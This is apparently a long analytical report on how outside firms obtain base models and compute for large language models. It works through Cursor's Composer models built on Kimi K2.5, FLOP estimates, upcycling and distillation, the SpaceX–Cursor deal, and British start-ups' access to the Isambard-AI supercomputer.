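| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Cursor's improvement over Kimi K2.5 depends heavily on the test. On CursorBench the gain is 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual it is nearly nine points using Cursor's score for the base model, but less than one point using Moonshot's. The two companies ran the model in different software, which can easily change a coding agent's score by that much. On Terminal-Bench the gain is over ten points using either company's base score, which is the best evidence in the table that Cursor's training improved the model's general ability as a coding agent.

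CursorBench's tasks come from private code, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers, and its instructions are short and vague, as real requests often are. But it favours models trained in Cursor's editor. Composer 1 narrowly beats Kimi K2.5 on it, despite being well behind on both public tests. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 do well without that training, but some of the 25 points probably come from familiarity with the editor.

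With Composer 2.5, scores on the public benchmarks rose to 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3 on Terminal-Bench. It scored 63.2 on a harder version of CursorBench, against 52.2 for Composer 2. The Decoder's headline, *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, is fair for two of these three tests, but on Terminal-Bench Cursor reports 82.7 for GPT-5.5, about 13 points higher than Composer 2.5.

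Independent tests put Composer 2.5 slightly behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at coding. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines three tests in its Coding Agent Index. On that index, Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's software, GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Anthropic's, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer cost an average of $0.44 per task and Opus $4.14. Composer 2.5 easily qualifies as frontier-adjacent for coding, but these results don't show how it would do at anything else.

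### How much compute went into Composer

Neither Cursor nor Moonshot has published a total in FLOP, but Moonshot's token counts allow a rough estimate for the base. Moonshot trained it in two long runs. The first produced Kimi K2, which processed 15.5 trillion tokens, according to NVIDIA's model card. Moonshot then took a version from near the end of that run, attached a network that reads images, and trained the combination on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images. A further 0.7 trillion or so taught it to handle long documents and videos. The first formula gives

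6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (31.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

over four times as much as Trinity Large.

Cursor has described its own contribution only as a share of the total compute. For Composer 2, Synopticon Research quotes Cursor's Aman Sanger as calling the extra training "a 4× scale-up". The base model accounts for a quarter of the total if the 4× includes it, or a fifth if it doesn't. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into its own training. Its chart splits the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, according to Build Fast with AI, a company blog. Moonshot's two runs used nearly the same number of tokens, so the equal split suggests that Cursor worked out the base's compute from token counts.

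| Model and reading of Cursor's figure | Base (FLOP) | Cursor's training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, 4× including the base | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2, 4× on top of the base | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5, 85% by Cursor | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

By these rough calculations, which take the companies' figures at face value, Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 used about 25 times as much compute as Trinity Large's main run.

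It is possible that Cursor did that much training. Cassano said that the company has tens of thousands of GPUs. If it used 20,000 B300s at a fifth of their 16-bit peak speed, its share of the training would take about 23 days for Composer 2, on the lower reading, and about 44 days for Composer 2.5. Composer 2 was out by 20 March 2026, less than seven weeks after the 2 February date on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 paper, which leaves enough time for the 23 days. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the 44 days would cost over $100 million.

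Starting from Kimi therefore saved Cursor only about 15% of the computation in Composer 2.5. The savings in time and risk probably mattered more, because Cursor didn't have to assemble trillions of tokens of general text or risk the experts collapsing after the first trillion. A company with less compute would save a much larger share of the computation. If the thirty-person company continued training Kimi K2.5 on 1.9 trillion tokens, it would contribute about 6% of the total computation and Moonshot the other 94%.

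### What Cursor's percentages may count

The estimates for Composer could be wrong by a factor of two or more, mainly because Cursor doesn't say what it means by "compute". If it means operations, the table above needs no change. If it means chip time, Cursor's share of the operations is probably smaller, since chips run further below their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. For example, if both companies' chips had the same peak speed, but Cursor's averaged 15% of it and Moonshot's 35%, Cursor would have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to account for 85% of the chip time. The total for Composer 2.5 would then fall by nearly half, to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

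Chip time in reinforcement learning also depends on how efficiently the model generates its attempts. In theory, Cassano said, generation needs only a third as many chips as training, because generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the generation for Cursor, said developers more often expect to give generation twice as many chips as training. The same stage could therefore take from 1.3 to 3 GPU-hours in total for every hour on a training chip.

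The figure for the base is incomplete too. Moonshot released both the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Kimi K2 (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi K2*), but the Kimi K2.5 paper mentions only a post-trained version. That version had already been through reinforcement learning, which the token counts above leave out. Cursor may also have left out its failed runs and small experiments, which would add nothing to the compute in the finished model but would matter for budgeting. Anyone applying a legal compute threshold also has to decide whether Moonshot's share counts towards Cursor's total.

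### Upcycling

Composer kept the size and shape of Kimi K2.5. In upcycling, a developer changes the starting model's size and shape, usually by turning a dense model into a mixture of experts. Cosine is using this method.

For example, a developer might start with a dense model that has 8 billion parameters, with 5 billion in its feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) and 3 billion elsewhere. The developer replaces each feed-forward block with eight copies, called experts, and adds a router that picks two of them for each token. The new model has 3 + (8 × 5) = 43 billion parameters, of which 3 + (2 × 5) = 13 billion are active for each token.

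At first the larger model is no better than the old one. All eight experts are identical, so the weighted average of the outputs from any two the router picks is the same as the original block's output. The experts begin to differ only during further training, as each is trained on the different tokens the router sends it. Developers sometimes add a little random noise to the copies to speed this up.

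Upcycling saves the compute needed for the original pre-training and avoids the unstable start of training a new model. Training the enlarged model on 1 trillion tokens would take 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the dense model was pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, this is about a sixth of the compute used for that pre-training.

However, the extra parameters contain no new knowledge until the model has trained on enough new text. If the further training is too short, the developer ends up with eight nearly identical experts, which take up much more memory for little benefit. Each token also takes more computation to process than before, since 13 billion parameters are active instead of 8 billion. Because the experts all start out identical, they may never specialise as well as experts that developed separately. With a large enough budget, training a mixture of experts from scratch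 may give a better model.

### Distillation

Distillation doesn't require the new model to share any parameters with the old one. The developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the original form of the method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. At each position in the text, the loss is

**loss = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v))**

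where p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v and q(v) is the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

For instance, suppose that a text reads "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Treating "everything else" as a single token and using natural logarithms, the loss is

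0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.08 × log(0.08 ÷ 0.3) + 0.02 × log(0.02 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.23.

Training shifts all three of the student's numbers towards the teacher's. The student learns that Canberra is the answer and that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than most.

To do this, the developer needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, and the two models normally need the same vocabulary. In practice that usually means having the teacher's parameters. The simpler form needs only the teacher's written answers, which the student learns to predict like any other text:

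**loss = −log q(the token that the teacher wrote)**

If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and the student learns nothing about Sydney from that example. Averaged over many samples of the teacher's writing, the two forms differ only by an amount the student can't affect, so they push the student in the same direction. But written answers carry much less information per token, so the student needs more of them.

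Generating written answers takes fairly little compute. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a trillion tokens from Kimi K2.5 would take 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, around 1% of the compute used to train its base model, though the share of chip time would be higher. The student's developer saves the work of finding good answers, which might otherwise require human experts or a lot of trial and error.

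A student model can't easily learn what the teacher's answers don't show. It may copy the style of an expert answer without learning to solve new problems of the same kind, and a small student may lack the capacity to learn everything a large teacher can do. The teacher's answers are also little help on tasks it always fails. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit if a program can check the results, which may be one reason Cursor relied on it so heavily.

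Companies often distill from their own models. Moonshot used earlier Kimi models and in-house specialist models to write example answers to train Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained small extra layers to match Composer 2's probabilities, so that the model could draft several tokens at once and run faster.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor used a form of distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist during a session with hundreds of steps, the reward at the end hardly reflects that mistake. Cursor therefore goes back to that step and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that step only. The company hasn't published scores for a version trained without this method,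 so the method's effect on the results is unknown.

Developers also use other companies' models to prepare data, as DatologyAI did for Trinity Large, mainly by rewriting web pages. Rewriting passes on less of a model's knowledge than having it write questions and answers, because the facts come mainly from the original page. Preparing data with another company's model is lawful when the model's licence permits it, as many open licences do. Commercial labs commonly forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, but this rule is hard to enforce because an outsider who has only the finished model can rarely prove which texts it was trained on.

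### Depending on someone else's base

The European Open Source AI Index lists the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2 as a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. A modified version can add conditions, so a company that builds on an open-weight model has to check the terms of each release. A company that builds on Kimi K2 also can't rebuild it to fix a problem, because Moonshot has published the parameters but only part of the training code.

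Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but customers who cared where the model came from had to rely on outside reports at first. Moonshot confirmed those reports in a statement congratulating Cursor, which Willison (2026) quoted on 20 March 2026. Moonshot added that Cursor had access through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor named the base in its technical report later that month, and again when it announced Composer 2.5.

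Some customers do care where a base model was developed, as Arcee had found. Cursor's report names three candidates for Composer 2's base, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, all from Chinese developers. Trinity Large and Inkling have since given firms more choice of large American base models.

If Moonshot and its rivals stopped releasing their best models, Cursor would still have Kimi K2.5, because nobody can recall parameters that others have downloaded. It could also keep improving the model for a while, as it did from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5. But Cassano said that reinforcement learning brings quick gains at first, and that each later improvement takes a lot of compute. A company stuck with an ageing base model would probably fall further behind as the leading labs pre-trained new ones.

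Cursor already plans to stop relying on Kimi. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Most outside firms have no such partner. Repeating the pre-training of Kimi K2.5 at Arcee's efficiency would take roughly 7 million B300 GPU-hours, more than four times as many as the main run of Trinity Large took. That figure should fall as training methods improve, but for now a company with a million GPU-hours has far too little compute.

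## How an outside firm gets a large cluster

Cursor turned to SpaceXAI because few companies can get enough computing time for a very large model alone. An outside firm usually rents its chips, since building a data centre takes far longer than training a model. How hard it is to rent them depends mostly on how many the firm needs at once and how long it can commit to paying for them.

### Ways to buy computing time

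The simplest option is to rent by the hour. The customer takes a few machines, typically with eight chips each, and can return them at any time. This suits small experiments, but the provider doesn't promise that a thousand chips will be free when the main training run is due to start.

For its main training run, a firm normally reserves a block, meaning a fixed number of linked chips for a set period, and pays for them whether or not it uses them. The end date can also force engineering decisions, as when it led Arcee to make six fixes at once.

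Providers negotiate the price of large blocks privately, so there is no standard late-2026 price to put into a budget. A rough calculation still gives the scale. If the hypothetical thirty-person company reserves 1,000 chips for six weeks, it pays for

1,000 chips × 42 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.0 million GPU-hours.

The main run takes two of the six weeks, which leaves four for setup, failed starts and post-training. At assumed rates of $2 to $5 per GPU-hour, the block would cost about $2 million to $5 million. If the software doesn't work on the new chips for the first two weeks, the firm wastes a third of that money.

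The largest buyers sign multi-year contracts. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its data centres, according to Futurum's *SpaceX S-1*. The agreement runs through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, according to SpaceX's filing as quoted in cachecow's discussion thread, also titled *SpaceX S-1*. The 35 months at the full rate come to almost $44 billion. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the monthly payment would rent about 340,000 chips around the clock, more than 160 times as many as in Arcee's cluster. Start-ups can rarely sign such contracts, because the data centres' owner has to believe that the customer will still be able to pay in three years.

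A firm that lacks the cash can sell shares to an investor and spend the money on chips, or give the owner of a cluster a stake in return for using the cluster. Cursor's deal with SpaceX was an unusual version of the second arrangement.

Some companies specialise in serving smaller customers. Prime Intellect, which supplied Arcee's cluster, has over 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualised revenue, according to SVDaily. Even if all that revenue came from renting out chips at $5 an hour each, it would amount to only about 2,300 chips rented all year. An order for 2,048 chips is therefore very large for such a company.

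### Why linked chips are harder to get

A thousand chips in one building are more useful to a model developer than a thousand spread across twenty cities, because chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run took about 390,000 steps in roughly 80 days, or about one step every 18 seconds. In each step, groups of chips process different pieces of text and calculate changes to the model's parameters. The groups then have to average those changes before the next step can begin.

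At two bytes per parameter, one full set of changes for Marin's model takes up about 1.07 terabytes. Sending it would take over 14 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and nearly a minute and a half at 100 gigabits a second, which is still five times as long as the training step itself. Inside a good cluster, the exchange takes around a second because each chip has a link of several hundred gigabits a second and sends only its own portion. A mixture of experts also needs fast links because the experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at many layers within every step.

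Developers can reduce the traffic between distant sites by letting each site train separately for many steps and averaging the results occasionally. So far they have mostly tried this on much smaller models, and a company with one chance at a main run has good reason not to experiment with it.

All the chips in a rented block have to be free at the same time, so the provider must turn away smaller customers or leave chips idle as the start date approaches. A fault in one machine can stop the whole job, so the customer needs spare machines and engineers on call.

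The generation step of reinforcement learning depends much less on having chips in one place, as Cursor showed by spreading it over four clusters around the world. A firm that starts from an open-weight model can therefore make more use of scattered chips available on the market.

### What limits supply

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, names chip manufacturing, data-centre infrastructure and power generation as the main constraints on AI's growth. SpaceX sells computing capacity and was trying to attract investors, so it had an interest in making capacity look scarce. But it also spent as if it believed this, putting $7.72 billion, 76% of its capital deployment in the first quarter of 2026, into AI infrastructure, according to Futurum.

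AI chip production depends partly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to the processor. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Newer chips also need more of it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than three times the 80 in an H100. SpaceX hopes to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab. By June 2026 it had agreed only on a general framework with Tesla, so Terafab won't relieve any shortage soon.

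Chips also need a building with enough electricity. SpaceX says the industry benchmark for bringing a new 100-megawatt data centre online is about two years. It says it got the first cluster running in 122 days at Colossus, its Memphis site, and in 91 days at Colossus II. The comparison somewhat overstates SpaceX's speed, because the company put Colossus in an existing factory and counts only the days to the first cluster. A start-up that needs chips this year can't wait for a new site, so it has to compete for existing capacity.

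Part of SpaceX's speed came from renting gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, the turbine rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure had a fleet of 600 megawatts, and about 400 of those served xAI. xAI also accounted for 67% of the 1,700 megawatts in Solaris's order book. A company that tried to rent from Solaris later would have found most of its turbines already taken.

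Leading labs also lease finished clusters. In a post quoted by Willison, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Smaller firms might otherwise have rented blocks of the older cluster. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google, which designs its own AI chips, has also signed a deal for SpaceX's computing capacity.

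Despite these limits, outside firms have gotten smaller clusters. Arcee got 2,048 of the newest chips, and Marin got its 768 chips several weeks early. Tens of thousands of linked chips are harder to get, because only a few sites have that many and the leading labs want them too.

### Nvidia as supplier and investor

Nvidia makes most of the chips that outside firms want and owns parts of several of those firms. It has made large investments in Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. It was also among the investors who put $130 million into Prime Intellect.

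Nvidia's money matters because other investors have been reluctant to back companies outside the leading labs. AI start-ups raised $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took nearly two-thirds of it in three deals. Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, said that other investors repeatedly refused to back the company because its success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Nvidia has reason to want such companies to succeed, because companies that run open-weight models need chips and a market with many model builders makes Nvidia less dependent on a few very large customers.

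An investment from Nvidia helps a firm pay for chips, and it may reassure a cloud company considering a long contract with that firm. It's less clear that Nvidia also gives these firms priority in deliveries. None of the published terms promise that, and Arcee got brand-new B300s without Nvidia as a named investor. If Nvidia did favour the firms it invests in, other start-ups would have a hard time proving it. It is safer to conclude only that Nvidia influences which outside firms can afford a large cluster.

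### Cursor and SpaceX

By April 2026 Cursor had released Composer 2 and wanted to train a much larger model. In mid-April it began renting computing power from xAI, which let it use tens of thousands of chips for its latest model, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. CNBC reported on 19 April that Cursor was also in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026).

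Two days later, on 21 April, SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor. Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute", and that it would now use Colossus. SpaceX could either pay Cursor $10 billion for the joint work or buy the company for $60 billion later in the year, according to *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026).

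SpaceX offered Cursor money as well as the use of its cluster, although a firm that needs a cluster normally pays the owner. Few start-ups could negotiate such terms. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) notes that Cursor had more than a million daily users and revenue of about $2 billion a year. SpaceX had an enormous cluster but, in The Next Web's analysis, no leading application to use it for.

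Cursor announced on 18 May, when it released Composer 2.5, that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. It said that Colossus 2 had the equivalent of a million H100s. On 16 June, SpaceX said in a regulatory filing that it would go ahead with its purchase of Cursor, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Around then, a Cursor co-founder said that the new model would be out within weeks and would use ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

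Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, on 8 July. Cursor had already agreed to be sold to SpaceX, but it was still legally a separate company then, as Bloomberg dates the completion of the takeover to 14 August. Axios described the acquisition as already complete.

Grok 4.5 was released 78 days after the partnership. It is almost certainly the model that Cursor announced in May, because the timing fits, both companies trained it, and it covers work beyond coding, as the co-founder had said it would. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* doesn't repeat the claim about tenfold compute or give the date training began.

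### Whether the work fits into 78 days

By the rough estimate for Composer 2.5, ten times its total compute would be 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4.5 trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. If there were 50,000 of them, each with the 16-bit peak speed of a B300, and they reached 20% of that speed, they would need

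(4 × 10²⁶) ÷ (50,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 206 days. With 90,000 chips at 30%, training would take 76 days, which leaves almost no time for preparation or testing.

The companies may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic, and the estimate for Composer 2.5 could be double the true figure. Part of the training may also have begun before the partnership. According to the personal blog *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (alby13, 2026), Musk announced on 8 April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including six Grok models with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. Neither company has said whether Grok 4.5 came from one of those runs. If it did, Cursor spent the 78 days joining a large project that was already under way, and a firm starting with an empty cluster would probably need longer.

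### What Cursor brought, and what it gave up

SpaceXAI's history is good evidence that compute was not enough by itself. It had one of the world's largest clusters before it worked with Cursor, yet few businesses used its models, and Bloomberg describes a series of job cuts and restructurings.

Cursor contributed trillions of tokens of data, including records of how programmers work with its agents. Its engineers also knew how to make difficult tasks for reinforcement learning. For Grok 4.5, they specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment in which the model would practise. Cursor says that some of these environments would otherwise have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. SpaceXAI supplied the chips. It was also an AI lab with its own staff and years of experience in pre-training, a stage Cursor had deliberately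 put off learning, so it could give help that a company renting the same number of chips would not have had.

The published results don't settle how good Grok 4.5 was. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", comparing it to Anthropic's Opus line. Cursor left CursorBench out of its launch comparison because an earlier copy of Cursor's code had accidentally been included in the training data, giving the model an unfair advantage.

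The joint work has continued since the takeover. Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and had a longer reinforcement learning run. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the new model scores 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, against 20.3% for Grok 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 37.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 57.9%. The larger base model and longer training probably account for much of the improvement, though Cursor also changed the training tasks.

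Cursor gave up its independence in return for this access. It is now a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, and its largest models carry SpaceXAI's brand. This limits the deal's usefulness as a route for outside firms, because Cursor did not remain one. Cursor might have stayed independent if SpaceX had paid the $10 billion, but that was SpaceX's decision.

### Firms with money and no model

Reflection AI had money but took longer than Arcee to produce a model. It had raised more than $2 billion, about a hundred times what Arcee spent on its four models, but by August 2026 it still hadn't released its first open model. The Wall Street Journal expected one later in the year. Thinking Machines Lab, which Nvidia also backs, released its first model about a year and a half after its founding. Arcee took six months from its decision to a preview of Trinity Large.

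A lack of compute may have held Reflection back even though it had $2 billion, because a company with money still can't train a model until a provider has a cluster free. Reflection hasn't published how many chips it had or when they arrived. It may also be attempting a much larger model than Arcee's. A new company also has to hire a team, collect data and write training software. Cursor and SpaceXAI already had all three in April 2026. Arcee also had an experienced team, and it paid other companies for much of the rest.

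Cursor's claim that compute was its bottleneck is believable because the company already had a working reinforcement learning system, a large supply of data and customers waiting for its next model. A firm that still lacks these could pay several dollars per chip per hour for a large cluster that sits partly idle while its team gets ready to use it.

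## The United Kingdom's national supercomputer as a training site for start-ups

A start-up that can't pay for a cluster can sometimes get free computing time from a government. Britain offers this mainly on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the University of Bristol runs. The government paid £225 million for it, according to the university's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. It has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and opened fully to users in August 2025.

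Each GH200 joins a GPU of the H100's generation to a general-purpose processor. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as an H100's. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives the whole machine's advertised speed as over 21 exaflops (21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), or nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ per chip. A GH200 reaches that speed only with 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros, which few training runs can use, so 10¹⁵ per chip is the safer figure for training estimates.

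In a year, the whole machine can supply

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours.

The supercomputer has a contracted life of five years, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025), so the purchase price comes to about 94 pence per GPU-hour. Electricity and staff may add to that, but it is still low compared with the $2 to $5 assumed earlier for rented chips.

### How a start-up gets time

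The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched Sovereign AI in April 2026. This £500 million programme invests in British AI companies, much as a venture capital fund would, and also offers them fast visa decisions and computing time on the AI Research Resource, a national pool of supercomputers. The pool includes Isambard-AI, its main machine, and a smaller one at Cambridge.

Applicants must show that they do substantial AI research and development in Britain. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, the programme then considers the work's technical quality and importance to national capability, how the company could grow, and whether it needs so much compute. Successful start-ups can each get up to 1 million GPU-hours free, though some of the first recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investment.

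Only some of the first six recipients train language models:

- Prima Mente builds models of biological data, such as DNA sequences, to study Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.
- Twig Bio is developing a model that helps design microbes for manufacturing.
- Odyssey trains "world models", which learn from sights and sounds as well as words.
- Cursive, which former DeepMind researchers founded, works on agents that keep learning while people use them.
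- Doubleword sells software for running finished models.
- Cosine is planning a large language model for coding and other work in regulated industries.

The department said it expected to allocate computing time worth tens of millions of pounds over the year, but it did not say what share of Isambard-AI it would set aside for start-ups. At an assumed £2 per GPU-hour, £20 million would buy 10 million GPU-hours, about a fifth of the machine's annual supply. Six full awards would use about an eighth of that supply.

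Demand was much greater. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if nobody else used it. In June 2026 the programme announced that it would double the compute available to start-ups, again without giving totals. If that gave them two-fifths of the machine, as roughly estimated above, supplying the hours requested would take three and a half years.

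The requests probably overstate what firms need, because the time is free. But the average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, so at most about a third of the applicants can have asked for the limit of one million.

### A trillion parameters in a matter of weeks

At the machine's opening in July 2025, Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, told ITPro that it could train trillion-parameter language models in a matter of weeks. The second formula for training compute gives a way to test this. If one developer had every chip for 30 days and reached 40% utilisation, it would get

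5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The largest award gives

10⁶ GPU-hours × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Halving the utilisation halves both results:

| Computing time | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the largest award | 500,000 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Largest award | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Whole machine for 30 days | 3.9 million | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

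For a large mixture-of-experts model, the 20% column is probably more realistic. Marin reached about 19% on newer chips and Arcee only about 10%. Isambard-AI's network, at 200 gigabits a second, is also slower than the links in many newer clusters.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a good test of McIntosh-Smith's claim. It is a sparse model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. By the first formula, its pre-training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The whole of Isambard-AI would need 16 days for this run at 40% utilisation and 32 days at 20%. The claim therefore holds for the main run of a sparse model, but it fails for a dense trillion-parameter model, which would occupy every chip for about 16 months on the same amount of text, even at 40% utilisation.

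He made the bolder claim to TechInformed that a "latest-generation model" would take a few weeks. The leading models of 2026 would take far longer. By the rough estimates in earlier sections, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and Grok 4.5 perhaps ten times as much. At 40%, the whole machine would need seven months for Composer 2.5 and nearly six years for Grok 4.5, which is longer than the machine's contracted life. Even if the Grok estimate is double the true figure, that run would take almost three years.

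A start-up with a full award could do about half of Kimi K2's pre-training at 40% utilization, or a quarter at 20%, with no compute left for experiments or post-training. By comparison, Arcee's main run used 1.6 million GPU-hours on faster chips.

### Sharing the machine

About 1,000 research projects and more than 4,000 people used Isambard-AI in its first year, and demand exceeded capacity in every call for access. McIntosh-Smith told TechInformed that the first open call, which lasted only a few weeks, brought in enough work to fill the machine for a year. The university keeps about 5% of the machine for its own research. If 1,000 projects shared the whole year equally, each would get about 48,000 GPU-hours, so one full award to a start-up uses as much time as about 20 average projects.

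On a shared supercomputer, users normally submit jobs to a queue, and software starts each job when enough chips are free. A job that needs 1,000 linked chips may wait far longer than one that needs eight. Operators also commonly limit how long a job can run, so a developer has to save the model, stop and rejoin the queue. Waiting uses no GPU-hours, but it can turn three weeks of training into several months.

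How much this affects the start-ups depends on what kind of access they have. The University of Bristol calls it "dedicated" but does not say what that involves. A block of chips reserved for several weeks would work much like a commercial lease, but with a reserved number of GPU-hours, a start-up would still have to wait for enough chips to become free.

A fixed allocation also leaves a company little compute to spare for failed training runs. Arcee's unsuccessful first attempts at Trinity Large may have used as many as half a million GPU-hours, half the largest British award. A company in that position on Isambard-AI would have to apply for more time or pay for it. McIntosh-Smith said private businesses could bid for time at competitive rates if the government approved.

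The general-purpose processor in a GH200 is an Arm chip, while most cloud servers have Intel or AMD processors, which use a different instruction set. Software compiled for one won't run on the other, so a team also has to rebuild its programs and find Arm versions of the libraries they depend on. McIntosh-Smith said that companies used to the public cloud could pretty much drop their code onto the machine and run it. That is more plausible for a standard program than for a large training system with many custom parts.

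One research group's experience suggests that moving to the machine takes effort. When Laura Shemilt of the Rosalind Franklin Institute spoke to TechInformed, her team had used about 30% of its 13,000 hours and had put much of its work into scaling its models on the new chips. The difficulty may have come more from running on many chips at once than from Arm. The centre's staff help start-ups with this kind of work, and the Arm problem should shrink as more developers move to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which also contain Arm processors.

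### Cosine's plan for Lumen Sovereign

Cosine, founded by Alistair Pullen and Yang Li, was among the first start-ups to get time on Isambard-AI. Its coding agents can run on customers' own machines, even without an internet connection. According to Startups Magazine, the software handles more than 38 programming languages, including old ones such as COBOL and Fortran that banks and defence companies still use.

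In June 2026 Cosine announced that BAE Systems, BT, HSBC, Lloyds and other large institutions would help it design a model called Lumen Sovereign. They signed memoranda of understanding, which normally don't commit anyone to buy the model. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) gives a budget of 500,000 GPU-hours and a target date of late 2026. About a third of the computing time is for software engineering, and the rest is for other work in regulated industries, such as testing computer security, investigating suspected money laundering and coordinating clinical trials.

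To save time, Cosine planned to upcycle a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* gives the intended size as 1 trillion parameters, with 49.2 billion active on each token. The model would have 192 to 256 experts, six of which would run at a time.

The budget is small for a model of that size. Training on each token takes 6 × 49.2 billion operations, so 500,000 GPU-hours would cover

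(7.2 × 10²³) ÷ (6 × 49.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 trillion tokens

at 40% utilisation, or 1.2 trillion at 20%. The true number must be lower, because the same budget apparently has to pay for reinforcement learning too.

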